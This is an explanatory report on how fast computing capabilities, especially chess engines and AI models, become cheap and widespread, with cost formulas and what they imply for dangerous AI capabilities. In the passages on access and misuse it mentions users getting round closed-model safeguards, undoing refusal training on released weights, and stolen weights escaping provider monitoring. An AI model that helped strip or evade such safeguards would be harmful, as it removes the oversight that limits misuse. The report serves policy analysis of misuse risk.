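# How long computing capabilities take to go from first demonstration to cheap and widespread use, and what this implies for dangerous AI capabilities

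## What counts as a first demonstration and as commodity scale

Diffusion is the spread of a computing capability from the first machine that has it to the people who eventually use it. Expert chess play, speech recognition, machine translation, real-time graphics and image generation all began in laboratories or on costly hardware, and now run on ordinary phones and computers for almost nothing. That change took anywhere from months to decades. Part of the difference is real, and part depends on what is counted as the first demonstration and as commodity scale.

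The question matters because some AI capabilities are dangerous. AI models can break into computer networks in tests, and developers worry that some could help a novice make a biological weapon. A few companies control the strongest models and can monitor how customers use them, but other developers release models that anyone can download. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in mid-2026 that downloadable models were only four to seven months behind the strongest models at hacking. AISI regards that interval as time for defenders to prepare. Older technologies can help forecast such intervals only if they make a good reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to a new case to forecast it.

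### Capabilities, bars and lags

A capability is a task that a machine can do, together with how well it does it under given conditions. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes this from performance, which is a measured number such as an error rate. A language model's score at predicting the next word improves smoothly as developers spend more on it, while its ability to solve programming problems may appear abruptly. Measuring the lag between first demonstration and widespread use requires a number, because without one nobody can tell whether this year's phone does the same thing as an old mainframe. But the number is only a proxy for the capability, and two systems with equal test scores can differ a good deal in use.

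The first demonstration is the first public showing that a machine can reach a stated level of performance at a task, regardless of cost. That level is the fixed bar for measuring the lag, which is the time from the first demonstration to a stated later step, such as the same performance on a consumer device. The frontier is the best performance that exists at a given date.

The bar for a capability is a fixed level of performance, and it stays the same as the frontier advances. Pilz and colleagues point out that as hardware price-performance (the amount of computation a dollar buys) and algorithmic efficiency (how little computation it takes to reach a given level of performance) improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. A given budget also buys more performance, so the richest developers move ahead again. A phone can therefore stay behind the frontier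 indefinitely and still eventually pass every bar that the frontier once set.

For dangerous capabilities, the fixed bar is usually the better measure. A model that can help a novice build a weapon can do so whether or not a stronger model exists. The stronger model matters if defenders can use it to counter the weaker one. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in computer security, where defenders might use a better model to find flaws before attackers exploit them with a worse one. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

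Counting only public demonstrations can make the lag look shorter than it was, because a company may have had a capability for months before showing it. It is more worrying that developers do not always know what their models can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after a model is in wide use, in which case the demonstration would come too late to give any warning. The older cases offer little guidance on this problem, since it was always clear when a computer was playing chess.

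### Weights, copies and services

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs built from layers of simple connected units. The weights are numbers that set the strength of each connection, and they largely determine what the model does with a given input. Training means adjusting the weights repeatedly, using a very large set of examples, until the outputs improve. Running a model, also called inference, means using the trained network to compute an answer from a new input.

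Developing a leading AI system costs far more than running one. Development from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. The initial training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. But training produces a file of numbers, and anyone who has that file needs to pay only for running the system.

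An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and either offers the model through its own servers or does not offer it at all. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are free to use for any purpose, and people often call the four most restrictive levels "closed". They also distinguish open-weight models from open-source ones, since most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code. That matters much less to someone who only wants to run the model than to a researcher who wants to know how it was built.

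Distillation can transfer a capability out of a closed model even if the model's weights stay secret. Developers train a weaker "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so that the student learns to imitate it. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to start from.

With old software as well as new, what users can do without being detected or stopped depends most on who controls it. A provider-controlled service is access through a company's servers, which the company can monitor, restrict or withdraw. A private copy is software or a model that users run on hardware they control, so nobody else can monitor or withdraw it. A chess program on a phone is a private copy, even if it uses only hand-written rules and no learned weights. A translation website is a provider-controlled service, even if it is free and requires no password.

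Releasing a model's weights does not by itself give everyone a private copy they can run, because some models are far too large for a laptop. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of release decisions, gives the example of Kimi K3, which needs so much computing power that access effectively begins only when a user has both the weights and the means to run them. A user who rents servers to run such a model is only partly free of outside control, because the developer can no longer see or stop anything but the company that owns the servers could still close the account.

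### Four steps after the demonstration

People often say that a technology "became available" or "went mainstream" in a certain year. That can mean any of four things:

1. Consumer computer: someone reaches the bar on a machine that an ordinary household could buy, even if the software is still a prototype.
2. Free service: a company offers the capability free or nearly free, as a provider-controlled service.
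3. Private copy: people can get the software and run it themselves on an ordinary device such as a phone or laptop.
4. Mass use: hundreds of millions of people use it.

These steps need not happen in this order, and some may not happen at all. A capability can run on every phone without hundreds of millions of people wanting to use it. It can also reach that many people through a company's servers, even if none of them could run the model at home. Each of the five historical cases below therefore has a separate date for each step, where one is available.

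A capability reaches commodity scale when ordinary people can afford it, get it without permission and use it without expertise, and many do. A free service meets the conditions on cost, permission and expertise for everyday uses such as translating a menu. For dangerous uses, the provider can withhold permission: a chatbot's provider can let everyone write letters with it and still refuse to help with an attack on a power company. The same chatbot can therefore be at commodity scale for letters but not for attacks, though a private copy with its safeguards removed would end that difference.

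### Chess, counted from 1957 or from 1997

Chess shows how much the choice of starting date can change the measured time from first demonstration to widespread use. IBM's company history page *Deep Blue* gives two possible starting points. In 1957, IBM engineer Alex Bernstein wrote the first complete chess program, for the IBM 704 mainframe. The program took about eight minutes per move, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM programmer Alex Bernstein*. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion in a match.

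August 2009 can serve as the end of the interval for chess. That month, a program called Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires against a field that included grandmasters, scoring nine and a half points out of ten, according to ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009). HIARCS, which made the program's chess engine, says it ran on an HTC Touch HD, a mobile device with a 528-megahertz processor. Chess therefore took 52 years to reach a mobile device counting from Bernstein's program, or 12 years counting from the 1997 match.

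The 52-year count starts at one level of chess strength and ends at a much higher one. On the Elo scale, which measures players' strength, a beginner has about 800 points and the best humans have a little under 2,900. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the 1957 program at roughly 800, but warns that the sources for this are poor. The handheld device performed at 2,938 in Buenos Aires, some 2,100 points higher. Most of the 52 years went into making computers play better rather than making good play cheap. If the required level had stayed at beginner, a much weaker and earlier machine would have met it.

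1997 is a better starting date, but it is also disputable. AI Impacts notes that winning a short match does not prove the machine was the stronger player overall. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings, a machine first passed the best human in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2,902 and the top human rating was 2,851. If the first demonstration means the first machine rated above every human, the lag to the handheld device falls to three years. That figure is somewhat doubtful, because it relies on ten games by the handheld and compares ratings from separate lists for machines and people.

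The interval ending at the same Buenos Aires tournament is therefore 52, 12 or 3 years, depending on which event counts as the first demonstration. For estimating how fast a dangerous capability might spread, the 12-year figure is more useful than the 52-year one, because the danger begins when a machine reaches the level that matters rather than when it first attempts the task. The 52-year figure measures how long a field takes to get from a first working program to mastery.

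The end date is also debatable. ChessBase planned to put Pocket Fritz 4 on sale in October 2009, two months after the tournament, so the public could not yet buy the winning program. The Buenos Aires result also doesn't show how many people went on to use it.

### Which step matters for what

For misuse, the most important step is when people can get a private copy of a model. The provider of a service can monitor requests and block some of them. People still get round the safeguards of closed models, but the provider can then repair the safeguard, ban the user or, as a last resort, withdraw the model. AISI writes that these options are permanently gone once the weights are public. Developers can still train a model to decline harmful requests before releasing it, but a user who has the weights can often undo that training easily.

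Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been released. Websites that host models can take one down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle to casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. Theft would have the same result as release, and could be worse because closed models are more capable on average. As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights.

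An attack takes more than a private copy of a model. Commey separates the date when someone can get the weights from the date when they can use them effectively, and allows both to differ between groups. A state agency or a rich criminal group may not need to wait for a public release, because it can try to steal weights, distil a closed model or buy access through a middleman. Opportunists with little money mostly have to wait, as do many defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software. A single date for "the private copy" is therefore an average over people in very different positions, and is most accurate for those who depend on a public release.

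Economic gains depend on mass use much more than harm does. A handful of people with a private copy could do a great deal of harm, but they cannot raise a country's productivity, which depends on how many workers and firms use a technology and how heavily. Comin and Mestieri (2022), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, compared how technologies spread across countries over two centuries. Differences in when technologies arrived explain a significant part of the divergence in national incomes in the nineteenth century, while the explanation for the twentieth is how intensively countries used the technologies they had.

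Even heavy use of a technology can take a long time to show up in productivity statistics. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, whereas electricity took decades to produce a measurable gain in productivity, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature. Because the first figure counts users and the second measures an economic result, they do not show that AI is spreading faster than electricity did. Use also varies widely between countries. Bengio and colleagues report that by February 2026 at least 700 million people used the leading AI systems every week. These users made up more than half the population in some countries, but probably less than a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

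## How falling costs set the length of the lag

A first demonstration often costs far more than ordinary people can pay, so part of the lag is the time it takes for the cost to fall. If it falls at a steady rate, that time depends on only three numbers: the cost of reaching the fixed bar at the first demonstration (C0), the amount that a wider group can pay (C1), and the factor by which the cost falls each year (g). After t years the cost is C0 / g^t. Setting this equal to C1 and solving for t gives:

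lag = ln(C0/C1) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If something costs $1 million at first and its cost falls tenfold every year, people with $1,000 can afford it after three years.

For training an AI model, g is the yearly gain in hardware price-performance times the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a dollar buys twice as much computation and training needs a third as much, the cost falls to a sixth. Chess engines also got cheaper through faster hardware and better software.

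The lag depends on the logarithm of the starting cost, C0, so it is not very sensitive to that cost. When costs fall 3.6-fold a year, getting C0 wrong by a factor of two changes the lag by only about six months. An error in g matters much more, and g is the number researchers know least well.

### A check against past prices

Pilz and colleagues collected historical figures that allow a rough test. The price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a gain of 1.4 times a year. Between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy halved every nine months, a gain of 2.5 times a year. Multiplying the two gains before rounding gives a g of about 3.6.

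The reported prices fell at almost the same rate. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021, a 3.8-fold fall each year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

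The agreement is partly luck, because the result depends on which performance level and years are chosen. The computation needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, which is only 1.7-fold a year, or about 2.4-fold with the hardware gain included.

Suppose a capability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train, about the highest figure reported for GPT-4 in 2023. If costs fall 3.6-fold a year, a group with $1 million could train an equivalent model after about 3.6 years, and someone with $1,000 could do so after about 9. If costs fall tenfold a year, the waits would be 2 and 5 years. If only hardware improved, with price-performance doubling every two years, they would be 13 and 33 years. In this example, therefore, costs fall quickly mostly because of better training methods.

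### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues describe the same process with two functions. Hardware price-performance, f_h, converts an investment of i dollars into a number of operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts those operations into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

As either function improves, the curve of performance against investment shifts. Pilz and colleagues call the fall in the cost of reaching a given level of performance the access effect, and the rise in the performance that a given budget buys the performance effect. The lag formula measures only the access effect, and it assumes that costs fall by the same factor every year.

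The simplest version of their model keeps everyone's budget constant. The biggest spender reaches a new capability first, then organisations with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals, by which time the biggest spender has moved on to something better. In practice, the biggest spenders have also been raising their budgets. *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that frontier training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year.

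Each year's frontier therefore sets a bar with a higher C0. If the cost of a fixed bar falls tenfold a year, a group whose budget never grows waits about six and a half months longer for each year's frontier than for the previous year's. If the cost fell only 3.5-fold a year, the wait would grow by a full year every year. So a lag measured on older models may underestimate the lag for newer ones, at least for people who have to train a model themselves.

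Followers can catch up when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders can barely improve by spending more, while the cost of matching them continues to fall. The ceiling can also be set by what the task requires. A voice-controlled app that only has to recognise a short list of commands doesn't benefit from better accuracy on rare words.

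For a dangerous capability, a ceiling would remove defenders' advantage of having better models than attackers. Pilz and colleagues think that large developers might still defend effectively by running more or faster copies of a model. But the outcome would depend more on whether attack or defence is inherently easier in that field.

### How fast training costs fall now

Hardware is the better-measured part of g. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* covers AI chips sold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, and gives more weight to those that buyers spent more on. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which means it doubled every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a doubling time of 2.07 years for chips used in machine learning.

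Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Because the rate changed so much, an average can be misleading for a lag of only a year or so.

The estimate uses manufacturers' peak speeds and the prices that large buyers pay, so it is a poor guide to what a household gets for its money. Peak speed may also understate recent gains for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. According to a November 2026 *Data Insight* from Epoch AI, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

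Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary much more. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 90% interval for the halving time ran from 2 to 22 months. Their estimate covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

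More recent estimates are higher, and they include some later stages of training, such as teaching a model to reason at length before it answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one scale, has a central estimate of sixfold a year. But the result ranged from no progress to 50-fold, depending on which family of models the calculation used to relate computation to capability.

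Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, reviewed all these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Ho warns that the guess might be different on another day.

The most relevant rate for measuring a lag is how fast followers catch up. They have an advantage over the leaders because they know that the goal is achievable and can often train on the outputs of a model that has already reached it. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, found the least computation that any model had used to reach each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, and measured how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. After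 considering other research, Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

These rates are based on few models, and for one score level the method gave an absurd fall of almost 30,000-fold a year. A critic suspected that two models whose developers had used computation wastefully, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had caused the high results. When Scher left them out, the median was still 16-fold and the average 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection.

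The critic's other objections are stronger. Newer models' scores are more likely to come from training aimed at the benchmarks, and many newer models use more computation when they run, which a count of training computation leaves out. But the critic agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up, and forecast that the training computation needed to reach one score level would fall about 13-fold over the following year. Scher's central figure may be somewhat high, but the case for a rate well above the 2024 paper's 2.8-fold is fairly strong.

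The table combines several of these estimates with the current 49% hardware gain, again starting from a training cost of $100 million.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly fall in training cost | Wait for a $1 million budget | Wait for a $1,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (bottom of the ranges given by Ho and Scher) | 3× | 4.2 years | 10.5 years |
| 2.8× (Ho and colleagues) | 4.2× | 3.2 years | 8 years |
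| 10× (best guess of Ho) | 15× | 1.7 years | 4.3 years |
| 20× (central estimate of Scher) | 30× | 1.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 200× (top of the range given by Scher) | 298× | 10 months | 2 years |

The uncertainty is large enough to matter for policy. Someone with $1,000 might have to wait 2 years or more than 10.

### The price of running a model

Once a model exists, its users pay only to run it. Providers usually charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the price of a million input tokens fell from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. This 600-fold drop averages 3.9-fold a year. The price of GPT-3's level of performance must have fallen faster, because Gemini 2.0 Flash was better on most benchmarks than even GPT-4, which had cost $30 per million tokens.

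A test of teaching knowledge gives a cleaner comparison. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the best-scoring model available in April 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, scored 76% and cost $15 per million tokens. By June 2025, a small open-weight model, Qwen 3 8B, almost matched that score at 3.5 cents per million tokens, less than 1/400 of the price.

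Prices per token can exaggerate the fall in the cost of a task, because newer reasoning models write many more tokens before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year. The central estimates were 5.3-fold for difficult science questions and 11.7-fold for competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points the true change could have been zero. Scher's calculation from token prices alone gave a median of 37-fold.

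Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in price to algorithmic efficiency. To isolate this effect, they looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so providers can charge little above cost. They then divided out the improvement in hardware. The rest of the fall in price came from cheaper hardware and competition between providers.

Prices fell much faster for higher levels of performance. On the science questions, the price of a score in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. Distillation and designs that use only part of the network for each token may explain part of this. If the pattern continues, high running costs may not delay misuse for long, because a dangerous capability will probably be near the frontier when it first appears, and so its price would fall quickly.

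A new frontier result can still be very expensive to produce. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of getting the best available score rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, as developers built larger models that reasoned for longer. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Reaching $3 per task would take 4.3 years if the price fell fivefold a year, 3 years at tenfold and 2 years at 31-fold.

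### Where the formula breaks down

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as happened with image generators, others can use the model without paying to train it. Their access then depends on the best-funded developer willing to publish, even if no hobbyist could afford the training.

If this developer can spend a tenth as much as the leader, it will be about ten months behind if training costs fall 15-fold a year, and about eight months behind if they fall 30-fold. AISI measured a slightly shorter lag for hacking, of four to seven months. The assumed budget is only an illustration, but it shows that private copies can lag by several months even if training a model at home lags by several years.

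The cost of running a model could still keep people from using published weights, but Scher doubts that it will be much of an obstacle to serious attackers. In one experiment, using language models to write programs that exploit security flaws cost about $24 per success. Most attackers could afford that, so they would be limited mainly by whether the model can do the task.

The leader's spending is also a poor guide to what a follower has to pay. Media reports indicate that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). A follower that knows which methods worked can skip many of those experiments. But it still needs skilled researchers and suitable data, which do not get cheaper at the same rate as computation.

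Developers do not all benefit from the same efficiency gains, because many are kept secret. In 2019 OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms, but its 2023 paper on GPT-4 gave almost none of this information. Pilz and colleagues expect secret methods to spread through leaks, staff changing jobs and other developers discovering them independently. Until a method spreads, g is lower for followers than for the company that discovered it.

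Distillation is another way for followers to get some of the benefit of secret methods. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT while using about 3% of the original training computation. Ho suspects that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really better training data, including data that other models generate. If so, a leading developer could slow its followers somewhat by restricting access to its model's outputs. Catch-up rates were high from 2023 to 2025, when followers could learn from many strong models.

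Efficiency gains can also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. At small scales, a decade of algorithmic progress may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware. Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models in general implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms.

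With hardware included, these totals imply a g of 1.9 at small scales and 3.8 at large ones. The formula is therefore least reliable for the smallest budgets, where further savings may be harder to find. The small-scale figure has more direct support, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the researchers had to extrapolate to the 10^23 of a large modern model.

Most of the measured gain at large scale came from two changes. The move from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. A constant g therefore averages over a few big jumps, and the next jump may come later than that average implies.

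Hardware can even become more expensive. In 2026 demand from AI data centres caused a worldwide shortage of memory chips. In December the market research firm IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and by another 16.5% in 2027, to $682, with no relief until the second half of 2028 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). The August estimate for 2026 was 27.6% (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*).

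Over the two years, the average phone price would rise by about half. If the cost of a device that can run a given model rose by the same proportion, the lag would grow by about four months if costs otherwise fall 3.6-fold a year, and by about two months if they fall tenfold. The average also rises when cheap phones leave the market, so it is a poor measure of what any one phone costs. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

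The delay could be much longer than a few months for people who would have bought those phones. A model's weights have to fit in a device's memory, and memory is the component in short supply. Data centres are likely to get new memory first, so the shortage should delay private copies on cheap phones more than it delays provider-controlled services.

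## Chess engines: from a supercomputer to a phone

In chess, the effects of better hardware and better software are fairly easy to separate, because anyone can run an old program on a new computer or a new program on a slow one. The fixed bar here is beating the world champion in a match at normal tournament speed. The speed matters because computers do much better in fast games. According to Hsu (1999), who designed the chips for IBM's Deep Blue, a computer first beat a grandmaster in a five-minute game in 1977, but none did so in a regulation game until 11 years later. Deep Blue met the bar in May 1997, when it beat Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½.

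### How Deep Blue worked

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the position at the end of each line, and works backwards to find its best move, assuming the opponent also plays well. A position usually has 30 to 40 legal moves, as Regan notes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, so the number of lines grows extremely fast as the program looks further ahead. Most programs therefore use alpha-beta pruning, which skips the remaining replies to a move once the program has found one that refutes it. At best, this lets the program look about twice as far ahead in the same time.

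Deep Blue had 30 general-purpose processors, each controlling 16 special-purpose chess chips, for a total of 480. In a search 12 half-moves deep (a half-move is one move by one player), a single processor examined the first four half-moves, all 30 processors examined the next four, and the chips examined the last four. The number of positions grew about a thousandfold with every four half-moves, so the chips handled more than 99% of them. The processors also followed forcing lines, such as a series of checks, about 40 half-moves deep.

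Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. IBM's history page gives 200 million for the whole machine, but that speed was typical only of quiet positions. IBM's engineers report in their technical paper an average of 126 million in the longer searches of the 1997 match, and a peak of 330 million.

The chips scored positions using more than 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king and whether a pawn could reach the far side of the board before the enemy king caught it. To save time, a chip first made a quick estimate and did the full calculation only if the estimate was close enough to matter. The engineers could change each feature's weight through software, and did so between games of the match.

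Beating Kasparov took better evaluation of positions as well as speed. An earlier version with 216 chips lost to him 4–2 in February 1996. The engineers decided that its search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch improving how it scored positions. Tests in early 1997 suggest that the improved scoring was much better than other programs' scoring. A single chip, slowed by a hardware bug to about the speed of the fastest commercial program on a PC, won all ten games against two of the top commercial programs.

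Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what one of Deep Blue's chips did to process a single position. By that estimate, Deep Blue matched a computer running about 8 trillion instructions a second, far more than any home computer could run in 1997.

### Nine years to a PC and twelve to a phone

IBM refused Kasparov a rematch and dismantled Deep Blue, but other programmers reached the same level without it. The table shows the main matches and the tournament a phone played in.

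| Date | Program and machine | Result | Positions searched per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Deep Blue, with 480 special chips | Beat Kasparov, the champion, 3½–2½ | 126 million on average |
| October 2002 | Deep Fritz, on a PC with eight processors | Drew 4–4 with Vladimir Kramnik, the new champion | About 3 million |
| January 2003 | Deep Junior, on a commercial computer | Drew 3–3 with Kasparov | About 3 million |
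| November–December 2006 | Deep Fritz 10, on a commercial computer | Beat Kramnik, still the champion, 4–2 | 8 to 9.5 million |
| August 2009 | Pocket Fritz 4, on a phone | Scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament without the champion | Under 20,000 |

The 2002 machine used 900-megahertz Pentium III processors, according to ChessBase, the company that publishes Fritz. It searched at about a fortieth of Deep Blue's average speed. Fritz's draw with Kramnik falls just short of Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997, but Kramnik had a copy of the program to practise against for several months, an advantage Kasparov lacked. Kasparov also drew a shorter match with another version of Fritz in November 2003.

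Deep Fritz clearly reached the bar in 2006, and the international chess federation's notice *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (FIDE, 2006) confirms the score. The margin overstated the program's advantage a little, because Kramnik lost one game by overlooking a checkmate in one move. But the program outplayed him in the last game, and Kramnik admitted it, according to ChessBase (2006).

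The winning computer may not have been one that a household would own. ChessBase's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* describes it as a Transtec server, while ChessBase's *Historical riddle* describes it as a Fujitsu Siemens machine with a Core Duo processor. Either would have been ordinary commercial hardware without special chess chips.

A cheaper computer could probably have won with better software. *Rybka's immortal game* reports that Jeroen Noomen, who worked on the rival program Rybka, ran about 650 test games and estimated that Fritz 10 was about 100 rating points weaker than Rybka. In October 2004, an older version of Fritz on a 1.7-gigahertz laptop scored 3½ out of 4 against three grandmasters, though none of them was Kramnik or Kasparov. A consumer computer could therefore perhaps have won a year or two before 2006.

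To judge the phone's result, we need to know how Elo ratings work. The Elo system predicts that a player rated d points above an opponent will score a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points. This is half for equally rated players and about 76% for a player with a 200-point lead. Players gain rating points when they score more than predicted and lose them when they score less.

HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009* lists the ratings of the phone's ten opponents in Buenos Aires, which ranged from 2,342 to 2,522 and averaged 2,427. Kasparov, rated about 2,815 in 1997, would be expected to score about 9 out of 10 against them, half a point less than the phone did. The result therefore shows that the phone was much stronger than an ordinary grandmaster. It is consistent with the phone being as strong as Kasparov, but doesn't prove it.

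A performance rating is the rating that would predict a player's actual score. The phone's published performance ratings are 2,938, from the formula above, and 2,898, from an older version based on the normal distribution. A single game can change both figures a lot. If one of the phone's wins had been a draw, the higher figure would have been only about 2,810.

Regan's method relies less on the opponents' ratings. It compares a player's moves with those a strong chess program rates best, and converts the result to the Elo scale. It puts the phone's moves in Buenos Aires at 2,905, plus or minus 165, and Deep Blue's in 1997 at 2,850, plus or minus 190. These ranges overlap too much to tell the two apart, though the method measures accuracy better than it measures how hard a player makes things for the opponent. *Pocket Fritz 4 imbatible para los humanos*, an article in the Argentine newspaper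 La Nación, gave a lower estimate, comparing the phone's play to that of one of the world's 50 best players.

Twelve years is a reasonable estimate of the lag from Deep Blue to a phone, but it may be a little short. The lag to a commercial computer was about nine and a half years. These programs were cheap, and users ran private copies of them. When the phone won its tournament, ChessBase was selling the previous version of Pocket Fritz for €49.99.

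Free programs soon became at least as good as paid ones. Stockfish, which anyone can download, copy and modify, was the strongest program or close to it throughout the 2010s. By 2019 superhuman strength was common. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, SSDF (2019), 39 combinations of program and computer had ratings of 3,100 or more, many of them using a 2.4-gigahertz quad-core PC. It is hard to say when use became widespread, because nobody counts how many people run a free program on their own devices.

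### How much came from software

In *Komodo 8*, ChessBase writer Silver (2014) tested two strong players' claim that chess programs had improved over the previous ten years only because computers were faster. Silver ran a new program, Komodo 8, on a 2013 phone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading program from 2006, on a modern quad-core desktop. The phone was about 50 times slower, but Komodo won 5–1, with four wins and two draws.

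Silver had to enter the moves by hand, so the match had only six games. Komodo won all four decisive games, which would happen about one time in 16 if the two sides were equally strong. But even a tied match would have shown that eight years of better software could make up for a 50-fold difference in speed. ChessBase sold Komodo, which is a reason for some caution, though Silver published the moves of all six games.

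*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tested how slow a computer could be and still play chess at Kasparov's level. Hippke ran about 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8, released in 2016, played slowed-down copies of itself and older programs. Hippke slowed each copy by limiting the number of positions it could search in a game, then used old benchmark results to estimate which computers could have searched that many positions in tournament time.

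Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, had a rating of about 3,400 at full speed on modern hardware. Its rating fell to 2,850, about Kasparov's peak, when the computer was slowed to 68 million instructions a second. A 100-megahertz Intel 486, a home computer processor introduced in 1994, runs about 70 million. A home computer running Stockfish 8 could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke calls this a hardware overhang, meaning that computers are already powerful enough for a capability but nobody has written a good enough program.

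By Hsu's conversion, Deep Blue did over 100,000 times as much computation as that 486. Regan's account of search methods helps explain how a program could manage with so much less. With alpha-beta pruning alone, each extra half-move multiplies the work by about six, so looking 12 half-moves ahead takes roughly 2 billion steps. Modern programs also search less promising moves less deeply, which can bring the multiplier below two. At two, the same search takes about 4,000 steps. The program may miss something, but the time saved is usually worth more. Deep Blue's engineers knew of one such shortcut, null-move pruning, but did not think there was enough evidence to build it into the chips.

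Hippke says the computing estimates are probably off by about 20%, and certainly by less than 50%, which is tiny compared with the effect. The dates could be wrong by up to two years. The 486 in the experiment also had more memory than was common in 1994, but memory changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points. A more serious problem is that games between programs do not link their ratings to human ones, as Regan points out. Nobody has tested the slowed-down Stockfish against a world champion, so the claim that it plays at Kasparov's level is an inference.

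The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a different problem in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He argued that programmers design engines for the computers of their day, so a new engine may beat an old one on a modern machine partly because it is better suited to fast machines. That advantage would disappear on a slow machine. Christiano proposed two tests. The first measures how much less computation a new engine needs to beat an old engine running on its original hardware. The second measures how much more computation the old engine needs to beat the new one running on modern hardware. If the second number is much larger than the first, adapting to bigger computers explains much of the apparent progress.

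This objection does not weaken Hippke's result for 1994 and may strengthen it. Stockfish 8 was running on a far slower machine than its programmers had in mind, so an engine designed for a 486 might have done better. The objection matters more for comparisons made on modern hardware.

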